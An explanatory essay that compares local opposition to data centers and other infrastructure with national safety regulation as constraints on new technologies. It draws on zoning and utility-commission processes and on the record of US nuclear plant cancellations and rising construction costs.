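# Do local infrastructure fights constrain new technologies more than safety regulation does?

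## Local infrastructure fights and safety regulation: who decides what

Americans who want to hold back a new technology can oppose a particular project, such as a power plant, a transmission line or a data center, or they can press for safety regulation. A local infrastructure fight is a dispute over one project's land, power, water, noise or effect on utility bills. Local or state officials, utility commissioners or local voters settle it. Safety regulation makes permission to build, sell or run a technology depend on limits to the harm it could do, wherever it is. A national regulator can keep a nuclear reactor out of every county by refusing to approve its design, whereas a county board that refuses to rezone a farm for the reactor blocks it only at that site and doesn't rule on its safety.

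People have long asked whether local infrastructure fights or safety regulation constrained nuclear power more. The question has become current because residents of many towns now oppose data centers, the buildings full of servers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The answer depends on who holds which powers and on what counts as a constraint.

### One project and its approvals

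Suppose a developer wants to build a 300-megawatt data center on farmland at the edge of a US county. At full load it would draw about as much electricity as 250,000 homes. The developer has to choose a location and get permission to build there, a process called siting. "No single agency approves a data center," according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026). The same is true in other states, though the details differ.

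Zoning usually comes first. If the county's code already allows data centers on the land, the project may go through "by right", meaning officials must approve it if it fits the code. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out in *Establish Conditional Use Permits* that this leaves a local government with no permit to attach conditions to. In Utah, such a review generally doesn't need a public hearing either. Farmland, however, will probably need rezoning, which is a political decision. The planning commission holds a hearing, elected officials vote, and in some states opponents can then petition for a referendum. Residents can object without a lawyer or a technical case. The officials' vote is a veto point, a stage at which one body can stop a project by refusing consent.

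The process is also slow. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart of the Maryland process, puts rezoning at 12 to 24 months, the preliminary plan at 12 to 18 and the site plan at 6 to 9, with further stages for engineering drawings, grading and the building permit. Completed one after another, all the stages would take between four and about six and a half years. Few projects should take that long, since some need no rezoning or early sketch plan and many reviews can run at the same time.

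A local government can also delay a decision by adopting a moratorium, a usually temporary pause on accepting or approving applications for a kind of project. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research group in New York State, describes one in the town of Lysander, near Syracuse. More than 350 residents came to a board meeting in May 2026 to oppose a 300-megawatt proposal, and the board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium.

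A higher level of government can take the decision away from a lower one by displacing its laws, which is called preemption. In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority applies its own land-use standards within its project areas in place of the ordinary city or county process. Opponents of a project there cannot stop it by persuading the county to refuse rezoning.

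Environmental and water permits come mostly from state agencies, even where the underlying law is federal. The imagined data center needs diesel generators for power cuts, and their exhaust may require a permit under the Clean Air Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) explains that state or local agencies issue most of these permits under plans that the Environmental Protection Agency has approved. In Utah, the public has at least 30 days to comment on a draft air permit and can ask for a hearing. An opponent can later seek review in court. On-site air monitoring, where regulators require it, can add about a year. A developer who needs new water rights faces a 20-day protest period, but one who buys water from an existing provider usually skips that stage.

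Some states add a broader environmental review. In Minnesota, the review is not itself an approval, but agencies cannot issue permits until it is over, according to the state's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*. An opponent who prolongs the review therefore delays the permits and everything that depends on them.

Federal agencies get involved only if the site makes it necessary. Filling a wetland, for example, may require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Near a coast, a state's objection can block a federal permit unless the Secretary of Commerce overrides the objection on appeal.

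The developer also needs a grid connection. The local utility or the transmission system operator studies whether the lines can carry the new load and what equipment they would need. This is an engineering study, and the public doesn't vote on it. States have historically regulated such connections, and until 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, had never asserted jurisdiction over them, as the Washington Examiner noted in *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. In June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. FERC left states in charge of the terms of retail sales to large users, the choice of who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project itself, according to Troutman Energy Report's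 *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026).

The division between federal and state authority is still changing. In October, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, grid operators filed new proposals. PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

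Ratepayers, the customers of a utility, can see their bills rise when it builds for a new plant or a large new user. Michigan Public (2025) describes the worry that a utility will spend heavily on equipment for a data center, demand for AI will fall, the data center will close or use far less power than expected, and everyone else will pay for the equipment. State utility commissions try to prevent this through tariffs, the binding documents that set a utility's prices and conditions. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Very large electric customers and the PUC process* describes tariffs that charge a large customer for its own substations and lines and require minimum payments even if it leaves early. The utility and the customer then draft and file a contract, the public and consumer advocates comment, and the commissioners approve, deny or modify it.

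Opponents can formally take part in utility commission cases in some states. In Wisconsin, a person or group with a substantial interest can ask to become an intervenor, usually within 14 days of the notice that opens the case. Intervenors may present evidence, question the other side's witnesses and file briefs, and some qualify for compensation, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Public Participation*. In Oregon, parties can also challenge a commission's order in court, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Who Participates in Formal Proceedings*. Utah is less open, since its law on large users requires no notice or comment period for an individual contract.

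A win for ratepayers at this stage may not stop data centers from being built. In 2026, Wisconsin's commissioners refused to make ratepayers share the cost of power plants for data centers. WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs* quotes a Microsoft executive welcoming the tariff as a clear path to further investment in the state.

After building and fire permits, which are technical, construction can start. None of these bodies had to ask what the computers would do.

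### From statute to licence

A safety rule normally begins when Congress passes a statute and leaves an agency to write the details. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule and takes comments from anyone in the country, typically for at least 30 days. The White House reviews significant rules before publication. The agency does not have to follow the comments, but it responds to them when it publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. A court can strike down the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority or skipped a required procedure, and Congress can overturn it by a fast-track resolution.

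For some technologies, safety rules work through licences, and nuclear power is the fullest example. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant submits an analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, staff check this analysis, the surrounding population, the local geology and the emergency plans against the agency's regulations. An opponent can ask for a contested hearing, but must first show standing, which the NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings* ties to the petitioner's own legal right, property or finances. The petition must also raise a specific safety, security or environmental issue. Dislike of the project would not be enough, though it is enough to take part in a rezoning hearing.

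The licensing process has been changing quickly under pressure from Congress and the president to speed it up. The law requires a hearing on every new reactor, even if nobody contests the application. The NRC used to hold this hearing at the end, as a check on its staff's finished review. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) moves it to about 30 days after the agency accepts a complete application and makes it a forum for public input. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that another rule aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year, when earlier ones often took several years. In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent expert committee to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee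 Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC says the contested-hearing rule does not change the standards for a licence.

In nuclear regulation, one safety decision can cover many sites. The NRC can certify a standard reactor design for 15 years without reference to any site. A company that later uses the design does not have to argue the settled safety questions again, and opponents cannot reopen them in its licensing case. Zoning has no equivalent, so a data center developer who wins over one county board must start again with the next.

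### Where the categories overlap

The definitions are better at separating decisions than motives. A county board may cite traffic and noise when its members are really afraid of an accident. Meeting minutes seldom show which concern mattered more, so it is safer to classify a decision by its legal form, meaning who made it and whether it governed one project or a whole technology.

Local infrastructure fights and safety regulation are sometimes hard to separate. A national safety rule may depend on local cooperation, as at Shoreham, a finished nuclear plant on Long Island that never operated commercially after local and state officials refused to take part in its emergency plan. An air permit for a data center is also hard to classify. It applies a national pollution limit to one site, but it covers emissions from diesel engines and places no limit on the AI models inside the building.

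### Four measures of constraint

People who say an industry has been "held back" may mean cancelled projects, lost time, added cost, or lower output across the whole industry. Judging by different measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose an industry plans to open ten 100-megawatt data centers on the same day. In the first scenario, a county refuses one of them, and the developer relocates, building an equivalent in the next county eight months late and for $20 million more. In the second, no county refuses any, but a new national safety rule delays all ten by two years and adds $50 million to the cost of each.

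| Measure | One refusal, then relocation | National rule on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Projects cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Time lost | 8 months, for one project | 24 months, for every project |
| Cost added | $20 million | $500 million |
| Capacity lost over the first ten years | about 0.7% | 20% |

The safety rule reduced the industry's output about thirty times as much as the county's refusal did, although a count of cancellations would show only the county's effect. Different assumptions could just as easily reverse the result. If no other county would take the refused project, the industry would lose 10% of its capacity, while a mild safety rule that delayed every project by two months would remove less than 2%.

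Real disputes have the same ambiguity. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counts at least 100 localities that have approved moratoriums on data centers, but also argues that these will not slow the national momentum behind projects already under way. Both claims can be true, because the first is a count of local decisions and the second is a judgment about output. Output matters most in deciding whether a technology has been slowed, but it is also the hardest of the four to observe.

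### What the record leaves out

How much an obstacle constrains a technology is hard to measure because nobody sees what companies would have built without it. Announced projects are a poor guide. The Congressional Research Service quotes a statement by PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, that it had interest from more than 60 gigawatts of potential data centers, of which just over 13 were in advanced planning. If all the rest lapsed and someone blamed local opposition, it would seem to have stopped more than three-quarters of the potential capacity in PPL's territory, even though many of those projects would have lapsed without any opposition.

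Causes are also hard to separate in a single case. In Tonawanda, near Buffalo, hundreds of residents attended a meeting in June 2026, many of them to speak against a 300-megawatt data center on the site of a former coke plant. According to the Rockefeller Institute, the application was by then "on hold", and the stated reason was a backlog at the state's grid operator. The developer called the delay temporary. If the project is cancelled, opponents may take the credit and the developer may blame the grid, and either could be right.

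The opposite error is to miss projects that never reached an application. A developer may avoid a county where the last proposal met an angry crowd, and a company may drop a reactor design because it expects the licence to cost too much. Neither decision appears in a list of cancellations. Such a list probably understates the effect of safety regulation more than that of local opposition, because a national rule can discourage a whole line of products before anyone proposes a site.

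Selection bias in the famous cases also makes local opposition look stronger than it usually is. The best-known local fights are often well known because the opponents won, and few people write about a board that approves a substation after twenty minutes. Histories of safety regulation similarly cover bans and scandals more than rules that companies met at modest cost.

A better study would follow every application filed in one place over a fixed period to its end, including those that nobody opposed. Some partial lists exist. According to the Congressional Research Service, Virginia's environmental agency listed 184 air permits and 21 pending applications in November 2025, in a state with more than 660 data centers. Most of those data centers had not needed an air permit, so even a complete list of permits would miss most of the industry.

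## Three answers to the question

Because the records are so incomplete, most people with a view have reached it by reasoning about how each obstacle works. Some think local fights constrain technologies more, and some think safety regulation does. Others think a project's cost and customer demand matter more than either. Few of them set out to make this comparison. Organizers write about how to stop a data center, and supporters of nuclear power write about why reactors became so expensive, so their answers are partly inferred from arguments they made for other purposes.

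### Many chances to refuse

The people who organize local fights are the most confident in them. *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for city and county officials from Local Progress, a network of local officials, calls local governments "the frontline decision-makers" on data centers. Local Progress argues that the federal government is loosening its rules for technology companies, while a council can stop a project now. It recommends that officials ban data centers where state law allows it, and otherwise adopt a moratorium of at least a year and use the time to write stricter rules. This argument is about where opponents can win today, and it implies that local refusal constrains the AI industry more than safety regulation does mainly because there is so little safety regulation.

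Opponents also have several chances to win. In a roundtable led by Seidman (2026), Lee Ziesche, who organizes against a data center proposed near Tucson, Arizona, advised other campaigners to ask "Who or what locally has the ability to say 'no'?" There is usually more than one answer. Nakhleh, in *We can have clean energy (and other nice things)*, describes a solar project near Santa Fe, New Mexico, that was two years into a review by a hearing officer and a planning commission, with an appeal to the county commission likely to follow. Opponents need to win at only one such stage to stop a project. If a project needs six approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each, its chance of getting all six is 53%. That chance would be higher if the decisions were related, for instance because the same officials made several of them.

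Opponents have a stronger motive to turn up at hearings than supporters do. The Regulatory Review's *Rural Backlash Could Impede Climate Ambition* (2024) points out that the harms of wind and solar farms are local, while the benefits go elsewhere. Organizers describe data centers the same way. *The Costs of Data Centers to Our Communities* (Finn, Sugerman and colleagues, 2025) lists higher power bills, diesel exhaust, heavy water use and lost farmland among the harms to neighbors, and argues that a small group of wealthy companies takes the profit. Someone who expects a diesel generator across the road has more reason to attend a hearing than any of the millions of people who might get slightly better software, most of whom will never hear of the project.

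The economist Stephen Jarvis, in *The Economic Costs of NIMBYism*, tested whether officials respond to this imbalance. (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard".) He studied about 4,000 wind and solar projects proposed in the United Kingdom, including those that officials refused. Homes with a direct view of a wind farm up to 4 kilometers away lost 8–10% of their value. In wealthier areas, each additional £10 million of lost property value reduced a project's chance of approval by 2.4%. Officials gave less weight to wider benefits, such as the value of the electricity. Jarvis estimates that approving every project whose benefits to society exceeded its costs would have added 55% to the country's wind and solar power. Planning authorities had refused permission for most of these additional projects.

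Jarvis's study is unusually good evidence that local refusal can reduce an industry's output, because it covers failed projects as well as finished ones. But it can't show that local refusal constrains new technologies more than safety regulation does, because wind and solar farms are subject to few safety rules of the kind that govern reactors.

Opponents also benefit from not having to show that a technology is dangerous. In *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warns data center investors that residents can welcome AI and economic growth and still decide that their local zoning rules are inadequate for such large users of power. That conclusion may be enough to justify a moratorium or a change to the ordinance. The NRC, by contrast, would not grant a contested hearing on such a general complaint.

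Opponents may be able to constrain a project by delaying it, even without a refusal. A developer has to pay for land options, engineering and equipment long before a data center earns anything, and may later owe interest on large loans. On a $1 billion loan at 7%, a year's delay costs $70 million in interest alone. *Community negotiation guide*, from aiforlifelonglearners, suggests that residents intervene in utility cases while a grid connection is pending, because "Delay is real leverage." Brookings' *Eight facts about permitting and the clean energy transition* notes that community opponents can also slow a project by challenging its permits in court, even when federal permitting is quick.

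Large companies worry about this too. According to Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026), Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost of delays to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data center development in New Mexico. Local opposition contributed to the delays, as did permitting trouble and problems with the power supply.

Companies usually answer local demands by threatening to build elsewhere. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, argues that this threat works only on officials who want the investment. A council that doesn't want the data center gets its way if the developer leaves. The next county may be closed to data centers too. Miklian found local restrictions on data centers in 445 counties by October 2026, and 256 of them had no data center project on record, so many officials seem to have acted before any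 developer arrived.

Local governments exercised little or no veto power over infrastructure during earlier periods of industrialization, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Grid Locked* (2024). So even if local fights are a stronger constraint than safety regulation now, they may not have been for older technologies.

### Nationwide rules

People who think safety regulation is the stronger constraint are mostly thinking of nuclear power. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, makes their argument in detail in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, as does Roger Pielke Jr. in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute.

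Safety regulation is arguably the greater constraint because a national rule applies everywhere in the country. A data center developer who dislikes one county's terms can try another county, but an Ohio utility that dislikes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's terms cannot serve its customers from a reactor in South Korea. It has to comply or build something else, such as a gas plant. This reasoning is weaker for products that customers can import or use over the internet.

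The Breakthrough Institute thinks nuclear regulation adds more cost by making reactors more complex than through paperwork and long licensing proceedings. It says this complexity has grown as regulators have tried to prevent ever smaller risks. Its example is the EPR, a recent French design with two containment systems of steel and concrete and four independent backup cooling systems. The institute estimates that an EPR needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. A company has to pay for such features at every site, even in a town that wants the plant.

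National regulators can also change requirements after construction starts, which Pielke calls the "single best-documented driver" of rising US nuclear costs. During the 1970s, and again after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators applied new requirements to reactors already under construction. Builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. By then the owner had spent much of the money and couldn't move the plant.

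Local restrictions usually don't apply retroactively, because a permit gives a developer rights under the rules in force when officials issue it. Miklian reports that when Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large new data centers in March 2026, the council kept the existing rules for two projects already in permitting. The pause therefore did nothing to stop those projects.

The Breakthrough Institute bases part of its case on timing. It argues that two sudden increases in the cost of US reactors each followed a nationwide change in requirements. One came after Three Mile Island, and the other after Calvert Cliffs, a 1971 federal appeals court decision that applied a new environmental law to reactor licensing and led to a two-year halt in licences. Calvert Cliffs is an awkward example, though, because the plaintiffs opposed a single plant in Maryland and the law required a review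 of environmental effects in general, not only accidents. A local fight had produced a national constraint, so it's hard to say whether to attribute the higher costs to the fight or to the constraint.

Neither source claims that regulation was the only cause. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that varied designs, more expensive labor and materials, and utilities with little reason to control costs all played a part. Pielke lists changes during construction as one of five explanations for why costs rose in some countries but not others. Both also want looser rules, so they may overstate how much the existing ones are to blame. But many opponents of nuclear power long agreed that safety rules had made reactors expensive, though they thought reactors were dangerous enough to justify the expense. The rules probably did have a large effect, since people with opposite aims agree that they did.

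The argument may not extend to safety regulation in general. Regulators of nuclear power could withhold permission before a plant opened, demand changes to its basic design, and reopen questions the builder thought were settled. A rule that only requires companies to publish a plan or report accidents gives regulators none of these powers, even if it applies nationwide.

### Cost and demand

Others doubt that either kind of obstacle matters much when customers badly want the product. *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, by Allison Schrager, an economist at the free-market Manhattan Institute, responds to New York State's one-year pause on new data centers. Schrager considers the government's control over them largely an illusion, because "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will." A commenter on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a discussion on the Effective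 Altruism Forum, expects stricter land-use rules to fail because AI companies "would just pay more", as rich people do when housing is scarce.

Suppose a developer expects a profit of $30 million from one data center and $300 million from another. Both meet local opposition. For each project, overcoming the opposition would cost $80 million and moving would cost $50 million. The developer abandons the first project, since either option would cost more than the expected profit, and moves the second, which still earns $250 million. Opponents have kept both data centers off their original sites, but the industry has lost only the less profitable one.

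A national safety rule that added $80 million to the cost of each project would also end the weak project, while the strong one would pay the cost and stay at its original site. In both cases, the outcome depends on how the cost of the obstacle compares with the project's expected profit. If nearly every county refused, however, strong projects might be unable to buy another site at any price, and they would fail along with weak ones. A safety standard that no design could meet would have the same effect.

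Some signs suggest that opponents take credit for stopping projects that were already weak. The AI Now Institute opposes the data center boom, yet its paper *The Problem of Data Centers* argues that much of the forecast demand is speculative. It notes that developers tend to request power from several utilities for capacity they won't use, and that Microsoft has pulled back from multiple projects. If so, some proposals would have been dropped even without opposition.

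Miklian's data are also suggestive. He identified 24 cancelled projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement. Ten were cancelled before the restriction, eight after it, and six in the same month. The restrictions can't have caused the ten earlier cancellations, but opposition might have, because a developer may leave when it sees that a council is about to act.

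The other half of the argument is that strong projects still get built but cost more. Jarvis's British study offers some support. The wind and solar projects built by 2022 had lifetime costs of £142 billion, and he calculates that choosing better sites across different local authorities could have produced the same amount of renewable energy in the same years for 26% less, a saving of about £37 billion. Much of the cost of local planning therefore came from building in worse places. For data centers, Davis and Olson describe the obstacles as isolated bottlenecks that have not derailed the expansion, despite hundreds of local moratoriums. *AI Infrastructure's Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, calls the resistance regional and "manageable" for operators who treat it as a long negotiation.

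But Jarvis also found that 55% of additional wind and solar power would have been worth building. Local refusal can both raise costs and reduce output, so an economist who looks only at costs will underestimate its effect. Schrager doesn't ignore lost output, since she expects moratoriums to slow economic growth even though she doubts that they give a state much control over the technology.

The relative importance of cost can also change as a technology matures. Inside Climate News' *Community Opposition and Grid Challenges Slow the Pace of Renewable Efforts* quotes the land-use researcher Sarah Mills as saying that cost used to be much of the bottleneck for renewable energy. Developers now put community opposition and local ordinances among the top reasons for delays and cancellations. This shift makes sense because local opposition starts to matter once many projects are profitable, whereas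 projects that are too expensive wouldn't be built anyway.

### Where the answers conflict

These positions differ partly in emphasis, but they also imply different answers to four questions of fact.

If safety regulation stopped past projects, costs should have jumped soon after the rules changed, especially for plants that were half built. If local opposition stopped them, similar projects should have failed more often where residents could refuse them. If cost and demand decided the matter, cancellations should have clustered when demand forecasts fell or interest rates rose, including in places where nobody objected. These patterns can overlap. A delay caused by opponents may expose a project to a new safety rule, and both may keep it unfinished until demand falls.

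Even organizers worry that blocked projects will move elsewhere. Blaine Halverson, who helped defeat a data center in Menomonie, Wisconsin, compares the work to "whack-a-mole" in Dhenin (2026), *One Wisconsin City Beat Back a Data Center*. AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* calls for broader protections so that local restrictions don't push data centers into neighboring communities. This is one reason to seek a national halt, which more than 500 organizations now support, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026).

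The answer probably differs between technologies. A wind farm needs strong wind, so a good site is hard to replace after a refusal. Data centers can go in many more places, though they still need land, power and a network connection. Miklian says researchers will need to follow developers for longer to tell abandoned projects from relocated ones.

Blocking a facility locally may not prevent the harm people fear from the technology. Refusing a reactor removes the risk of an accident at that site, but a company that is refused a data center may train the same AI model in another building, even though residents avoid the noise and water use. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes land-use fights as a proxy for broader anxiety about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. If that is right, residents may win the local dispute without changing what worried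 them. The legal scholar Aziz Huq's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) and Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) both treat local fights as insufficient by themselves, and the writer Andy Masley doubts that the backlash will do much for AI safety on its own.

Safety regulation can also slow a technology a great deal without making it much safer. The Breakthrough Institute argues that the NRC spends great effort on radiation doses too small to have any observable effect on public health.

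**Can a higher level of government override the block?** In Britain, developers can appeal to a national inspectorate when a local authority refuses them. Jarvis found that appeals raised approval rates from 41% to 51% for wind projects and from 73% to 78% for solar projects, so most refusals of wind farms stood. In the United States, some state governments have ordered municipalities to process data center permits faster and narrowed the grounds for refusal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). Others are considering statewide moratoriums.

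ArentFox Schiff doubts that federal policy can easily remove local concerns about power, water and land. A president can't simply order counties to rezone farmland for data centers. National safety rules are easier to undo in one respect, because Congress can repeal or weaken a rule for every site at once. Congress might also preempt state safety laws without replacing them, and still leave counties their zoning powers.

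## Nuclear power: safety rules, local refusal and cost

American utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors between 1953 and 1978, and then none for about three decades. During those years federal safety rules became stricter, opponents fought many individual plants, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected. Safety regulation, local opposition and weak economics could each plausibly explain the industry's decline. Federal agencies recorded costs, delays and reasons for cancellation plant by plant, so researchers can check how much each factor mattered.

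### Why utilities cancelled 100 reactors

The main record of cancellations is *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), by the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics. Utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982. These would have supplied almost 110,000 megawatts, or 45% of all the nuclear capacity ever ordered. Eighteen were already under construction, and utilities had spent a total of about $10 billion on the 100.

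The agency took the reasons for most of the expensive cancellations from the written decisions of state utility commissions, and asked the utilities about the others.

| Reason given | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Loss of cost advantage over other plants | 18 |
| State refusal of a required certificate | 6 |

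The numbers add up to more than 100 because most cancellations had several reasons. Utilities cancelled five reactors only because they couldn't raise money on reasonable terms. No utility gave regulation as its only reason.

Until 1973, forecasters expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, which would double it in ten years. Then the Arab oil embargo raised fuel prices and slowed the economy, and by 1982 regional forecasts ranged from 1.8% to 4.2% a year. At 3% a year, demand grows by about a third in ten years, so a utility that had planned for a doubling had ordered far too many plants.

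Private utilities were also running short of money. They raised 30% of their capital from outside investors in 1965 but needed to raise 53% that way by 1980. Investors trusted them less by then, and the share of utilities with good bond ratings had fallen from 89% to 37% over the same years. The agency concluded that managers had a strong incentive to build as little as they could.

*Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, lists similar causes for power plants of all kinds: slower growth in demand, difficult financing, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power, and construction problems such as shortages of materials and skilled workers.

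The timing also points to demand. Utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 41 in 1973, just after a major tightening of federal licensing. Orders fell to 28 in 1974 and four in 1975, after the oil embargo. Utilities had cancelled 52 of the 100 reactors by the end of 1978, so the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and the rules that followed can't explain those cancellations.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had no trouble raising money. It still cancelled four reactors in August 1982, including one that was 29% complete, citing lower forecasts of demand.

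There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. First, commissions let utilities recover only the money they had spent prudently, so utilities had an incentive to blame something outside their control, such as falling demand. Second, the slowdown also affected coal, oil and gas plants, but utilities cancelled only 39 of those units in the same period, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. The Energy Information Administration explains that reactors were easier to give up because they took longer to build, cost more and had less predictable costs. Safety rules contributed to all three. Demand and finance were probably the leading causes of cancellation, but safety rules helped determine which plants the utilities cut.

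Local refusal appears much less often in the record. Residents strongly opposed Bell Station, a reactor in New York State, because they expected it to heat the water of Cayuga Lake. Environmentalists objected to two reactors that would have used the Hudson River for cooling. At Bailly, near a state park in Indiana, the construction permit expired during a delay that consumer groups had prolonged. The utility had spent $191 million and completed half a percent of the plant. These four reactors and the six that state authorities refused to certify make ten. The state decisions concerned need and cost. Wisconsin's commissioners, for example, were not convinced that customers there needed the Tyrone plant, and New York's siting board preferred a coal plant to the two reactors at Jamesport, on Long Island.

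California's 1976 law against new reactor sites may account for up to four more, though it applied to the whole state. (The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983.)

### State commissions and the money

A count of ten probably understates local resistance, because it leaves out disputes over electricity rates. A state commission that refuses a rate increase may leave the utility unable to pay for a reactor. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), a history of the industry by two Caltech economists, reports that a Georgia utility deferred two reactors in March 1973 because the state had denied it a rate increase. The Energy Information Administration also noted that consumer groups were pressing commissions to hold rates down. Rate disputes are local fights, so some of the 44 cancellations attributed to finance should be counted partly as local resistance, though nobody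 has worked out how many.

Commissions also had to decide who would pay for reactors that never produced power. The agency examined 21 sites where the loss exceeded $50 million. At 16 of them, at least one commission chose a compromise in which customers repaid the utility's spending in instalments, usually over ten years, but in most cases paid no return on the unpaid balance. Under those terms, a utility that lost $200 million would collect $20 million a year for ten years, which at a 10% discount rate is worth only about $123 million at the start. Utilities could also deduct the loss from their taxable income. The agency estimated that in a typical case investors bore about 28% of the cost, ratepayers 30% and income taxpayers the rest.

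Some states were harsher on utilities. Oregon voters had passed a measure that barred utilities from charging for property not yet serving customers, and the state's commissioner made two utilities write off their cancelled reactors at shareholders' expense. Wyoming's commission also refused to let one of these companies recover any of its costs. Ohio's commission allowed partial recovery for four reactors, but the state's supreme court overruled it. New York, however, consistently allowed full recovery.

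These refusals came after the cancellations, so they can't have caused them. They may have discouraged other utilities from ordering a reactor they might not finish. Generous treatment could also lead to cancellations, because a utility could start recovering its money quickly if it cancelled a plant but had to wait if it only postponed it. The net effect on the number of reactors is unclear.

### How safety rules raised costs

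A new safety rule costs most when regulators issue it during construction. Suppose a utility has spent $600 million on a half-built reactor when regulators require stronger supports for its pipes. Engineers redo their calculations and drawings. Workers remove finished supports and install new ones, while electricians due to work in the same rooms wait. If the extra work costs $50 million and delays the plant by a year, interest at 10% on the money already spent adds another $60 million. The delay also gives regulators more time to issue another rule before the plant opens.

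According to Pielke, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 federal guides to acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Most individual changes were affordable. Montgomery and Quirk report that new emergency cooling requirements in 1971 added about $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until 1975, estimated that all the safety and environmental changes of 1971 to 1973 together added about $90 million to the cost of a large plant ordered in 1973. Utilities then expected such a plant to cost roughly $600 million.

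The fullest official study of these costs is the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, published in 1986. The agency compared 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. It separated each plant's "overnight" cost, which is what the plant would have cost at 1982 prices if built instantly, from the costs that build up during construction, mainly financing. A rise in overnight cost therefore means builders used more labor, materials and equipment.

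| Construction began | Utility's first estimate | Final overnight cost | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 91 months |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 107 months |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 132 months |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 131 months |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 132 months |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 112 months |

Average cost, including financing, rose from about $700 per kilowatt of capacity for the earliest plants to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75, in 1982 dollars. About three-quarters of the increase was in overnight cost, which excludes financing. Interest contributed less than the pipe-support example might suggest, partly because inflation exceeded interest rates in several of those years.

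The agency then used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Each one-year delay in the start of construction was associated with about 9% higher overnight cost. The agency attributed this increase to the stricter rules in force at the start, after subtracting any savings from what the industry had learned. A 1% longer construction period was associated with 1.2% higher overnight cost. The agency warned that the extra time didn't itself cause the increase, because a long schedule could be a sign of new rules, poor planning, idle crews or low morale. It concluded that it could not use its data to separate the costs of regulation from those of management.

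The Breakthrough Institute relies more on the change after Three Mile Island. Its own analysts found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident and opened afterwards had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build. This comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect, because badly run projects were more likely to be unfinished when it happened. Of two reactors begun in 1970, the well-run one might open in 1977 and count as "before", while the badly run one is still unfinished in 1979 and counts as "after". Grouping plants by the year construction began, as the table does, avoids this problem, and costs then rise fairly steadily instead of in two jumps. The new rules may still have raised costs for plants begun years before the accident, since a plant begun in 1970 typically took 11 years to build and was therefore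 still under construction when the rules changed.

### Rules or management?

The strongest evidence that management mattered comes from comparing plants built under the same federal rules. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed construction themselves built reactors for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. Their costs also fell as they gained experience, while outside managers' costs did not. Perhaps only the most capable utilities chose to manage their own projects, but the difference would still be due to competence rather than regulation.

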